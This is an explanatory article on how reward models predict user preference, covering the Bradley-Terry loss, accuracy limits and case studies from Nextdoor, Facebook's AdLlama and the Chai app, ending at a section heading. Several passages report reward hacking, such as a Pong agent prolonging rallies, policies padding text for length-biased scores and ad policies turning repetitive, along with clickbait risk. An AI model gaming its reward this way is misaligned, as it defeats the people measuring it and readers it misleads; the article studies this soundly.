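# Reward models as predictors of user preference, and why one does not fit every product

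## What a reward model is and how it learns to predict preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text written by a language model. It takes a context, such as a question or a conversation so far, and a candidate text, and returns a number predicting how people will judge the text or respond to it. Companies use these scores to choose among drafts of a reply, to train language models to write higher-scoring replies, and to decide which version of a product to release. Engineers call the language model that writes the text the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward.

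Reward models exist because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and training involves far more attempts than people can look at. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They had people judge less than 1% of what the system did, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward for the rest. A chat product has the same problem, since nobody can read every reply before it goes out.

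### From user scores to comparisons

In 2017 a University of Montreal team entered the Amazon Alexa Prize, a competition to build a chatbot for Amazon's Echo speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes their system, in which 22 small programs each proposed a reply and a scoring model picked one. The team first trained the scoring model on nearly 200,000 ratings from crowd workers, who marked replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. They wanted to raise the scores Alexa users gave at the end of a conversation, but were unsure whether the crowd workers' ratings tracked those scores. So they fitted a second model to predict the user's score and called it a reward model.

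The model was simple by later standards. It used linear regressions on 23 features, including the length of the reply, the sentiment of the user's last remark and the number of turns so far. The team had 4,340 dialogues and kept 1,085 of them for testing. On the test dialogues, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout. The average squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a model that always guessed the mean.

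Serban and colleagues blamed the small dataset and the nature of the scores. Each user gave one score for a whole conversation, and that score became the target for every turn in it, so a single misunderstanding at the end could lower the target for a dozen good replies. Speech-recognition errors and the user's mood and expectations also affected the score. The team dropped every dialogue without a score, and they acknowledged that this biased the model, because users who left without scoring were probably dissatisfied.

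The same year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, working on video games and simulated robots, asked people for comparisons instead of scores. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such answers, gathered in under an hour. The researchers had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Comparisons also remove one source of noise in the Alexa data, because people don't have to agree on what a "4" means.

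Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a language model to predict which summary a person would pick. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against that reward model beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions, with about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of some 33,000 prompts.

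The basic method has changed little since. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes training on pairs as the dominant practice, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls models that output a single score the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The source of the labels has changed more. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists many projects in which a language model, instead of a person, judges which of two texts is better. Some developers collect no judgements and use an existing reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its rewards from one that anyone can download.

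Some reward models write a judgement in words before giving a verdict, though *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes that models with a plain numerical score still lead the standard benchmarks. Other methods train the policy directly on people's choices and leave the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. Zhong and colleagues report that these implicit rewards generally predict preferences less well than a separate reward model.

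### Building one

To build a reward model, developers start with a trained language model. At each word or word fragment in a text, the language model computes a long list of numbers, and it ordinarily uses the last list to predict what comes next. Developers replace the layer that makes this prediction with a much smaller one, called a "head", which multiplies each number in the last list by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the most common design. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model already trained to write summaries and gave it a head with random weights, so the first scores were meaningless. Training adjusts the head and usually the language model beneath it.

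The input is the context followed by the candidate text. A pointwise reward model reads one candidate at a time, while a pairwise reward model reads two together and predicts which is better. These terms describe the model's input, but they are easy to confuse with the form of the training data because most pointwise models learn from pairs.

Each training example is a preference pair: two texts written for the same context, with a label saying which was preferred. To learn from it, the model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score s, dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives

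P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

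The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made:

loss = −ln P(preferred over rejected).

Stiennon and colleagues used this loss in 2020, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the same one. The loss amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Using it doesn't require believing that human values come as single numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process of judgement.

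### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.8. The formula converts the difference, 1.2, into a probability of 0.77 that a person will prefer A. If the label is A, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, and if the label is B, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46.

During training, each recorded choice changes the gap between the two scores with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice. In this example, the expected label widens the gap with a force of 0.23, and the reversed label narrows it with a force of 0.77. A wrong label, from a person who misread or clicked carelessly, therefore has more than three times the effect of a right one. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of the expected choice from 0.77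 to 0.74 and keeps every prediction from exceeding 0.95, however wide the gap.

Adding 5 to both scores gives reply A 7.0 and reply B 5.8, but the difference is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds if the model adds 5 for one context and subtracts 3 for another, because the two texts in a pair always share a context and the constant cancels. Training on pairs therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. So a score of 7.0 for an answer to one question and 2.0 for an answer to another is no evidence that the first answer was better. The *Rufus-Air* developers found that their reward model gave high positive scores to both the preferred and the rejected answers in one public dataset, which also had by far the longest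 answers. The training pairs can't show whether such scores reflect better writing or an arbitrary shift for prompts of that kind.

Pairwise labels also omit how much better the preferred text was. Meta's Llama 2 team included this information by adding a term to the training objective that required a wider gap between the reward model's scores when annotators had rated the texts further apart. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the term after seeing diminishing returns.

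Annotators can produce pairs faster by ranking several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Each response appeared in many pairs, so when they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the model overfitted in a single pass, memorising the training data at the expense of new cases. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

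### Learning from a yes or a no

Users of a product rarely compare two replies. They see one, and they click or do not, react or do not, ask for another or carry on. Such an act is a user signal, something users do in a product that the company takes as evidence of approval or disapproval. It calls for a different loss. The model still outputs a score s, but the logistic function now applies to the score itself, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and p is the predicted chance that the signal will occur. With z equal to 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

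loss = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)].

A yes/no classifier's score has meaning without being compared to another score, because it predicts how often a signal such as a click will occur. A score of −2.0 predicts a 12% chance of a click, and the loss is 2.13 if the user clicks and 0.13 if not. Adding 5 to that score would raise the prediction to 95%, whereas adding 5 to both scores in a preference pair would not change the predicted preference. A company can check the classifier's predictions by counting how often the signal occurred.

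Lambert describes this loss for models that predict whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and notes that it is practical because each text has its own label and doesn't need to be compared with a second text. The disadvantage is that the effect of context no longer cancels out. Some users approve of almost anything, and some topics get reactions whatever the reply. A classifier can reduce its loss by learning which users and topics those are, and may learn little about what separates a good reply from a poor one in the same conversation. Learning this doesn't reduce the loss of a model trained on preference pairs, because both replies in a pair share the same context.

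### Accuracy and its ceiling

To test a reward model, developers keep some preference pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the preferred text the higher score. Random guessing would average 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. The measure is coarse because a correct ordering counts the same whether the scores differ by a little or a lot.

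A reward model's accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with annotators on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, which it had not been trained on. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the same model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers made a summary false by swapping the roles of the people in it, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. More data and larger models improved accuracy slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8.

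A reward model cannot reach perfect accuracy, because people disagree. Two annotators judging the same pair of news summaries agreed 66.9% of the time, only slightly more than the model's 66.5%. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The rate at which annotators agree puts bounds on how accurately a reward model can predict individual labels. If annotators judge independently, and each gives the majority's answer with the same probability q on every pair, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6% then implies a q of about 84%, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips, the highest possible accuracy is 72.6%. The true limit lies somewhere between, so an accuracy in the seventies may be close to the best possible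 or well short of it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show the effect in an experiment where the true scores are known. They used a large reward model in place of people and randomly drew 300,000 labels from its scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. The lower-scoring text was preferred in 33.6% of the labels, so even the model that generated them would match only 66.4%.

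### Three ways to use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N candidate texts, the reward model scores each, and the product shows the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, and it depends only on score differences between texts for the same context, which are all the reward model learns from training on pairs. The drawback is that the policy must write N texts for each one shown. Some papers call this rejection sampling. Developers also use it to make training data, by keeping the highest-scoring texts and training the policy to imitate them.

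Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the policy. The policy writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring texts more likely. Almost always there is a second term, a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = s(text) − β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model).

With β at 0.1, a text loses 0.3 points if the trained policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Keeping the outputs close guards against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

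The third use is evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of their model by the reward model's average score on held-out prompts. They also used these scores to pick the winner of a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would make the older GPT-3 follow instructions. Because the constant for each context is arbitrary, such averages are comparable only when both versions answer the same prompts, or prompts drawn at random from the same pool.

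Averages of this kind are forecasts, and two other measures test them. One is the win rate, the share of contexts in which a judge prefers one model's output to another's. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The judge can also be a reward model, but then a high win rate may reflect the judge more than the output.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Serban and colleagues compared six versions of their chatbot at once in this way, with about 200 users per version and each user counted only once. The version whose scoring model they had tuned to the learned reward averaged 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for a simple hand-written rule and 3.15 for the best version. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the shortfall against the rule could be chance, but the learned reward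 brought no visible gain. The best version had learned from a model of the crowd workers' ratings. This is weak evidence for preferring paid judges to users, because the crowd data was far larger, the training method was different, and another version built on the same crowd ratings scored only 2.80.

### When a higher score stops helping

A reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, and a policy trained to maximize its score will eventually exploit its errors. Over-optimization means pushing a policy towards higher reward-model scores past the point where what people want still improves. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked annotators to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality first rose, then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. At the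 weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Measuring the whole curve with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of humanity, trained smaller ones on its labels, and watched the gold score as they optimized against the small ones. For best-of-N sampling the gold score followed

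R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the drift penalty). The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β, and comes down again. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models were hardly better than chance. The penalty for drift, rather surprisingly, gave no better trade-off between drift and gold score, and acted much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

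Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Drift beyond that logarithm risks over-optimization, while drift well short of it misses gains the labels could support. Extra data helps less and less, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of their experiments, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. The formula fitted well, though for their smallest reward models the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well. The judge throughout was a 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule still has to be tested on human preferences.

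Reward hacking is a narrower idea, although many researchers, including Aouad and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. It means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward rather than by doing the task better. Christiano and colleagues found a clear example in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model sometimes learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them, and the player trained with it kept the ball in play for extremely long, repetitive rallies.

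The best-known flaw of reward models for text is a bias toward length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward by padding its answers. Six years later, *Rufus-Air* still subtracted a length penalty from its reward.

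### Whose preference

The formulas are the same whoever supplies the preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had not written the prompts, so an annotator could interpret a request differently from what the user meant. Their reward model predicts the choices of about 40 screened contractors who followed written instructions. The prompts were over 96% English and came largely from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page.

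The Alexa score predicts the rating that users gave after a spoken conversation. Only users who chose to rate are counted, and the audience changed over time. In the week after the first test, Serban and colleagues ran their winning version against one of the losers on new users, and the earlier winner scored lower, 2.92 against 3.06. The difference was within the range of chance, but the team suggested that fewer children were talking to the device as the summer holidays ended, and that adults had less patience with a chatbot that took risks.

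Anyone relying on a reward model's score first has to ask whose preferences the model predicts, how those people expressed them, and in which product. For instance, a reader who clicks on an email's subject line has not yet opened the email.

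## Predicting clicks on email subject lines at Nextdoor and ad text on Facebook

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, sends its users emails that each feature a single post from their area. The company used to generate the subject line by copying the first few words of the post. This kept the neighbour's own wording but sometimes wasted the space on a greeting such as "Hi neighbors". In 2023 Nextdoor had ChatGPT write the subject lines instead, and users clicked less. In one published example, ChatGPT's line drew 56% as many clicks as the opening words of the post.

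Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations in *Large Language Models for Social Networks*. OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT to win clicks, and ChatGPT's subject lines were sometimes too generic or wrong about the post. The team then told ChatGPT to pick out the most appealing part of the post instead of composing something new, and trained a reward model on Nextdoor's click data to decide, for each post, whether to send ChatGPT's line or the rule's. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 2, where one candidate comes from the old product.

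### Turning A/B tests into labels

The labels came from A/B tests that Nextdoor ran. For each post, one group of users received the rule's subject line and another received ChatGPT's. The line with the higher click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked, won. The team dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends. They also dropped posts where the ratio of the two click rates was between 0.9 and 1.1, because a gap that small doesn't show which line was better. About 50,000 labelled pairs remained, and ChatGPT's line won 40% of them.

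This kind of label pools the behaviour of hundreds of people, so a single careless click has little effect, but the label is still noisy. Suppose two equally good lines each go to 300 people, and 5% of recipients click. Each line will get 15 clicks on average, give or take about four, and the ratio will fall outside the 0.9-to-1.1 band by chance more than three times in four. At the minimum number of sends, the filter therefore keeps many pairs in which neither line is better. The comparison does at least control for the post's appeal, since both lines advertise the same post.

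Nextdoor trained the reward model through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other companies' software use its models. The team kept the language model's ordinary word prediction instead of fitting a numerical head. They gave the model a post and one subject line, and trained it to answer "Yes" if the line had won and "No" if it had lost. The score was the probability of "Yes". When using the model, the team added the same large bonus to its internal scores for both words. This made every other word practically impossible but left the difference between the two scores unchanged, so the probability of "Yes" is the logistic function of that difference. Zeng and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the starting model, while the team had earlier named "ada", a much smaller version of GPT-3.

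### What 67% accuracy was worth

Without training on Nextdoor's data, GPT-3.5 picked the winning subject line 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained pointwise model reached 66.85%. A pairwise version, which took both lines as input, reached about 65%, so giving the model both lines did not improve accuracy.

Random guessing, which would score 50%, is too low a baseline here. The rule's subject line, taken from the post's opening words, won 60% of the pairs, so always choosing it would score 60% if the test pairs were split like the rest. Always choosing ChatGPT's line would score 40%, close to the untrained GPT-3.5's score. A plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5 tended to choose lines in ChatGPT's tidy style, which Nextdoor's users did not favour.

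The reward model's seven-point lead over the simple rule was enough to be useful. If the model is equally accurate whichever line wins, it will choose ChatGPT's line for about 47% of posts, and that line will be the real winner in 57% of those cases. Sending ChatGPT's line for every post would be right only 40% of the time. The model helps by picking out posts where ChatGPT's line is more likely than not to win, not by improving any subject line.

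Nextdoor tested three versions against the rule and measured sessions, meaning visits to the app or website.

| Subject lines | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, asked to write an engaging line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, told to extract text from the post | −2.8% |
| Extracted text, with the reward model choosing between it and the rule's line | +1% |

The last version also raised the number of weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference of nearly four points between the second and third versions is better evidence for the reward model than the 1% gain over the rule. Nextdoor deployed the system to nearly 85 million users and capped subject lines at ten words because that limit had done best in a separate test.

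Users' tastes change, and reward models tend to lose accuracy on later data. Nextdoor therefore keeps sending both kinds of subject line to small groups of users, checks the model's predictions against their clicks every day, and retrains the model if accuracy falls by 10%. If that means a tenth of the original figure, retraining starts at 60.2%, almost exactly the accuracy of always picking the rule's line. If it means ten percentage points, retraining starts at about 57%, when the model would already be choosing worse than the rule.

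### When a good summary loses the click

The same team also tried GPT-3.5 on push notifications, this time without a reward model. Nextdoor's existing notifications showed only the first few words of a user's post. Users opened notifications with GPT-3.5's summaries 88% as often as the existing ones. In a second test, users opened notifications with text extracted from the post 94% as often as the existing ones, compared with 93% for a first-person summary and 86% for a summary phrased as a question.

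One pair of alerts suggests why. A parent had written a post headed "My kids got told by someone", and the existing alert cut off just before the parent said what the children were told. GPT-3.5's alert said that someone had told a neighbour's children they were too old to trick or treat. Anyone who read GPT-3.5's alert already knew the story and had little reason to open the app. Zeng and colleagues suggest this explanation and also suspect that retelling a neighbour's words in the third person put readers off. Their experiments changed too many things at once to separate the two explanations.

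Users may click because the text is appealing or because it leaves something out. A reward model trained on whether users opened these alerts would correctly predict fewer opens for the more informative summary, and so would learn to give it a lower score.

For emails inviting people to join, Nextdoor also had GPT-4 draft a paragraph about local posts, which an employee then rewrote. After a week, this version had produced 82% as many sign-ups as the standard invitation. The two groups were level by the fourth week, but by then both had received the same three follow-up emails. The standard invitation had been revised for years, and Zeng and colleagues think language models are better suited to new products than to text that people have already refined. They don't report trying their subject-line reward model on either the alerts or the invitations.

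### Millions of pairs from Facebook ads

Facebook's owner, Meta, offers a tool called Text Generation, which uses a language model to suggest variations on the ad text an advertiser has written. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Up to five versions can run at once, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often. Meta trained the tool's first models to imitate well-written ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which learned from clicks on earlier ads.

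The data came from the many advertisers who, before the tool existed, wrote several versions of an ad's text by hand and let Facebook find the most successful one. The picture, title and intended audience stayed the same. Any two versions of the same ad form a preference pair, and the preferred text is the one with the higher click-through rate. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. This gave them about 7 million pairs, 140 times as many as Nextdoor had.

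They also tried training a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better. A model can predict click rates fairly well by recognising whether an ad is for a restaurant or an estate agent, but that doesn't help it choose between two ads for the same restaurant.

Jiang and colleagues use "pairwise" and "pointwise" to describe the training data; both of their models score one text at a time. The difference in training data helps to explain why Nextdoor's pointwise model did well and Facebook's did not. Nextdoor's "Yes" and "No" labels came from comparing two lines for the same post, whereas Facebook's pointwise labels were raw click rates. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) removes the effect of the product in another way, by setting as its goal the click rate of the generated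 text minus that of the human-written text for the same item.

On pairs held out of training, Facebook's reward model picked the text with more clicks per view about 57% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report that the policy has 7 billion parameters but don't give the reward model's size. Part of the low accuracy comes from noise in the labels. At a click rate of 3%, an ad shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks. If two texts each get that many views and one has a true click rate 10% higher, it will get more clicks only about 70% of the time. Labels are more reliable for ads with more views, so the highest possible accuracy on this dataset is unknown.

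Each model beat the simplest alternative by about seven points, so Nextdoor's 67% does not show that its model was better. Nextdoor had removed the near-ties, and always picking the rule's subject line would score 60% on the remaining pairs. At Facebook, people had written both texts in every pair, so there was no such shortcut and guessing would score 50%.

### Who saw which ad

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks between two paired texts directly to the wording, but the audiences may also differ, because Facebook's delivery system determines who sees each version. Braun and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that advertising platforms show different ads to different mixes of people even during a test, so a comparison of click rates combines the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience.

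The problem is common on Meta's platforms. For *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta at least part-time, examined 181,890 A/B tests run by advertisers. They compared the audiences for the different versions on characteristics such as age, location and past activity. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen group who were not, the figure was 0.16%. Burtch and colleagues stress that Meta intends its A/B tests to work this way, since an advertiser wants to know how an ad will do with the audience Facebook will find for it.

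They found no imbalance when the versions shared every campaign setting, but only 20 tests met that condition. Facebook's preference pairs share their settings, but the feature that produced them directs more views to whichever text is doing best, and Jiang and colleagues don't measure how far the audiences for paired texts differed. If Facebook showed one version mainly to people who click on many ads, the reward model would have learned to score that version's wording higher because of who saw it. This problem affects Nextdoor's labels less, because the company split its users into groups before sending the emails.

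### Training the ad writer

At Nextdoor the reward model only chose between finished lines. Meta used its reward model to train the policy, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. For an advertiser's original text x and a variation y, training raised the average value of

s(x, y) − β × drift − α × length(y),

where s is the reward model's score and drift is the average, over texts the trained policy writes, of the log-ratio penalty described earlier. Length counts tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

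Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the policy had begun to write overlong ads. Suppose α is 0.01. A variation 40 tokens longer than another then loses 0.4 points relative to it. To offset this, the reward model must score the longer text 0.4 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that it draws the better click rate.

The penalties did not prevent over-optimization. The reward model's score kept rising during training, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which saved version of the policy to use, the team used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of ads. A second model can reveal errors specific to the first, but both were trained on clicks, so neither would give a lower score to an ad that got clicks by misleading people, while the human judges could.

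### The ten-week test

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or the best of the imitation models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, so a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good.

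The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. That analysis adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate, budget and line of business. Without the adjustments, the click rate was 3.44% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.04% for those without it, a relative difference of 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama received more clicks, with no detectable change in the number of times Facebook showed their ads.

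They also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8), although the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But with more versions of each ad to choose from, the delivery system has a better chance of finding a good one, so click rates could rise even if the average text were no better. The test measured the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, which was what Meta needed to know, but some of that effect may not come from the wording.

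The test also did not include a policy trained on a general-purpose reward model, which learns from annotators' preferences. AdLlama beat a model that had only imitated good ads, so it is unclear whether Meta needed its own click data to achieve this or could have used an existing reward model.

### Why neither model fits the other's job

Both companies trained a reward model to predict clicks, but the models learned from very different data, which is a reason to doubt that either would work well for the other company. No one has reported testing this.

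Nextdoor's subject lines competed with other emails in an inbox, while Facebook's ad text accompanied a picture in a feed that users were scrolling through. Nextdoor's model learned to choose between the opening words of a post and ChatGPT's extract from it, while Facebook's learned to rank several sales pitches by the same advertiser. Much of what helps a subject line on Nextdoor may be that it sounds like a real neighbour, but an ad for running shoes isn't drawn from a neighbour's post.

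Text length alone rules out a straightforward swap of the two reward models. Ten English words come to about 60 characters, and Facebook's model was trained on nothing shorter than 100, so every subject line would fall outside the range of its training data. Nextdoor's model takes a post as context, which an ad doesn't have. Both are cases of distribution shift, and a reward model gives no warning when this happens because it returns a score for any text.

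Zeng and colleagues trained their own model because "each social network's users have different tastes". They gave this as a reason for their design but did not test it by trying another network's model. The closest evidence is that GPT-3.5 scored 42.5% before training, so a capable general model could misjudge Nextdoor's readers badly. But GPT-3.5 was not a reward model and had never been trained to predict clicks. A model trained on Facebook's ads might do better, or it might make different mistakes with high confidence. Testing one on a few thousand of Nextdoor's labelled pairs would be enough to find out.

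### Clicks, purchases and clickbait

Advertisers generally want sales, but Jiang and colleagues use clicks because purchases are too rare to give a usable label. They acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for the conversion rate, the share of views that lead to a purchase. If one clicker in fifty buys, an ad with 2,000 views and 60 clicks might produce a single sale, which is too little data to compare its text with another.

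Clicks and purchases often rise together, but not always by the same amount. Meta reports that a newer model for choosing which ads to show on Instagram raised click-through rates by 5% and conversions by 3% among the users it targeted. If the number of views stayed the same, each click became about 2% less likely to lead to a sale. The ten-week test of AdLlama reported clicks but not purchases, so we can't tell whether the extra clicks were worth as much as the old ones. Some developers include sales in the reward. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing ads, combines the conversion rate with measures of creative quality and diversity.

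Clicks are an even less direct measure of satisfaction. Nextdoor (2024) told businesses that its reward model predicts whether users would prefer a piece of content, but the labels recorded only which subject line more users had clicked. Nextdoor's A/B test also measured sessions and weekly active users. Both would probably fall if users felt tricked often enough to stop opening the emails, but they measure use rather than enjoyment.

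Clickbait gets clicks at the reader's expense. A headline can earn a click by describing something the reader wants, or by hiding the fact that would have satisfied them. Both clicks produce the same label, so the labels give a reward model trained on clicks alone no basis for scoring the two headlines differently. Nextdoor reduced this risk by having ChatGPT take its subject lines from the post, which makes it harder to promise something the post doesn't contain. At Facebook, advertisers have to approve each text, but they also profit from clicks.

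Researchers ran into a version of the problem before large language models were widely used. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, set out to generate sensational headlines. They trained a scorer to distinguish published headlines that had drawn many comments from headlines written by a summarization program, then used its score as a reward. Maximizing the score alone produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. The training data may have contributed, since a scorer can separate those two groups partly by recognising machine-written text. Xu and colleagues got better results by balancing the reward against imitation of real headlines, and people judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

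A more recent approach gives clickbait a separate score. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) starts with neutral Reuters headlines and has GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as clickbait using specified tactics. It then uses both sets of headlines to train one model to detect clickbait and another to recognise the tactics. A developer can use these models to look for a more engaging headline without raising the clickbait score. But all the clickbait examples were written by a language model following instructions, and the labels don't reflect whether readers were disappointed. A detector trained on them may miss tactics that a policy discovers while learning to get clicks.

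## Three measures of a good reply in the Chai companion app

Chai is an app for talking to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that it has 10 million downloads from Google's app store. Chai Research, the app's developer, doubted that any single measure could define an engaging reply, so it looked for signs that a reply was bad.

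When Chai Research described its system, the app was serving more than 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of the replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on several such signals and tested them in the app. The models learned from the same kind of conversation in the same app, so differences between them come mainly from the choice of signal.

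### One conversation, three sets of labels

The data were 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply. A conversation with ten replies appears ten times, cut off after each reply in turn. Each entry records how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a new reply, and any star rating. Irvine and colleagues turned these records into yes/no labels.

The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as bad. The team settled on K = 2, so the second-to-last reply also counts as bad.

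The retry label is 0 if the user pressed the button that regenerates the reply, and 1 if not.

For the star label, the app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. The label is 1 if the rating reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and unrated replies have no label.

Suppose a user regenerates the fourth of ten replies, gives the sixth three stars, and leaves after the tenth. With K = 2, the continuation label is 0 for replies nine and ten. The retry label is 0 for reply four only. The star label exists only for reply six, and is 1 if the threshold is three stars and 0 if the threshold is four. A typical Chai conversation has about 11 replies, so the continuation label marks roughly 18% of replies as bad, which is close to the share that users retry, though the replies it marks are different.

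Both labels contain errors. People sometimes stop talking for reasons unrelated to the replies, such as dinner. Users who don't pay can send only 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of that length. The continuation label marks the last two replies in those conversations as bad, even though the app's limit cut the conversations off. The retry label has the opposite problem, because a reply counts as good when a user dislikes it enough to close the app instead of retrying. The team therefore also trained a reward model on a joint label, which is 1 only if the user kept talking and did not retry.

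### Thirty days with the best of four

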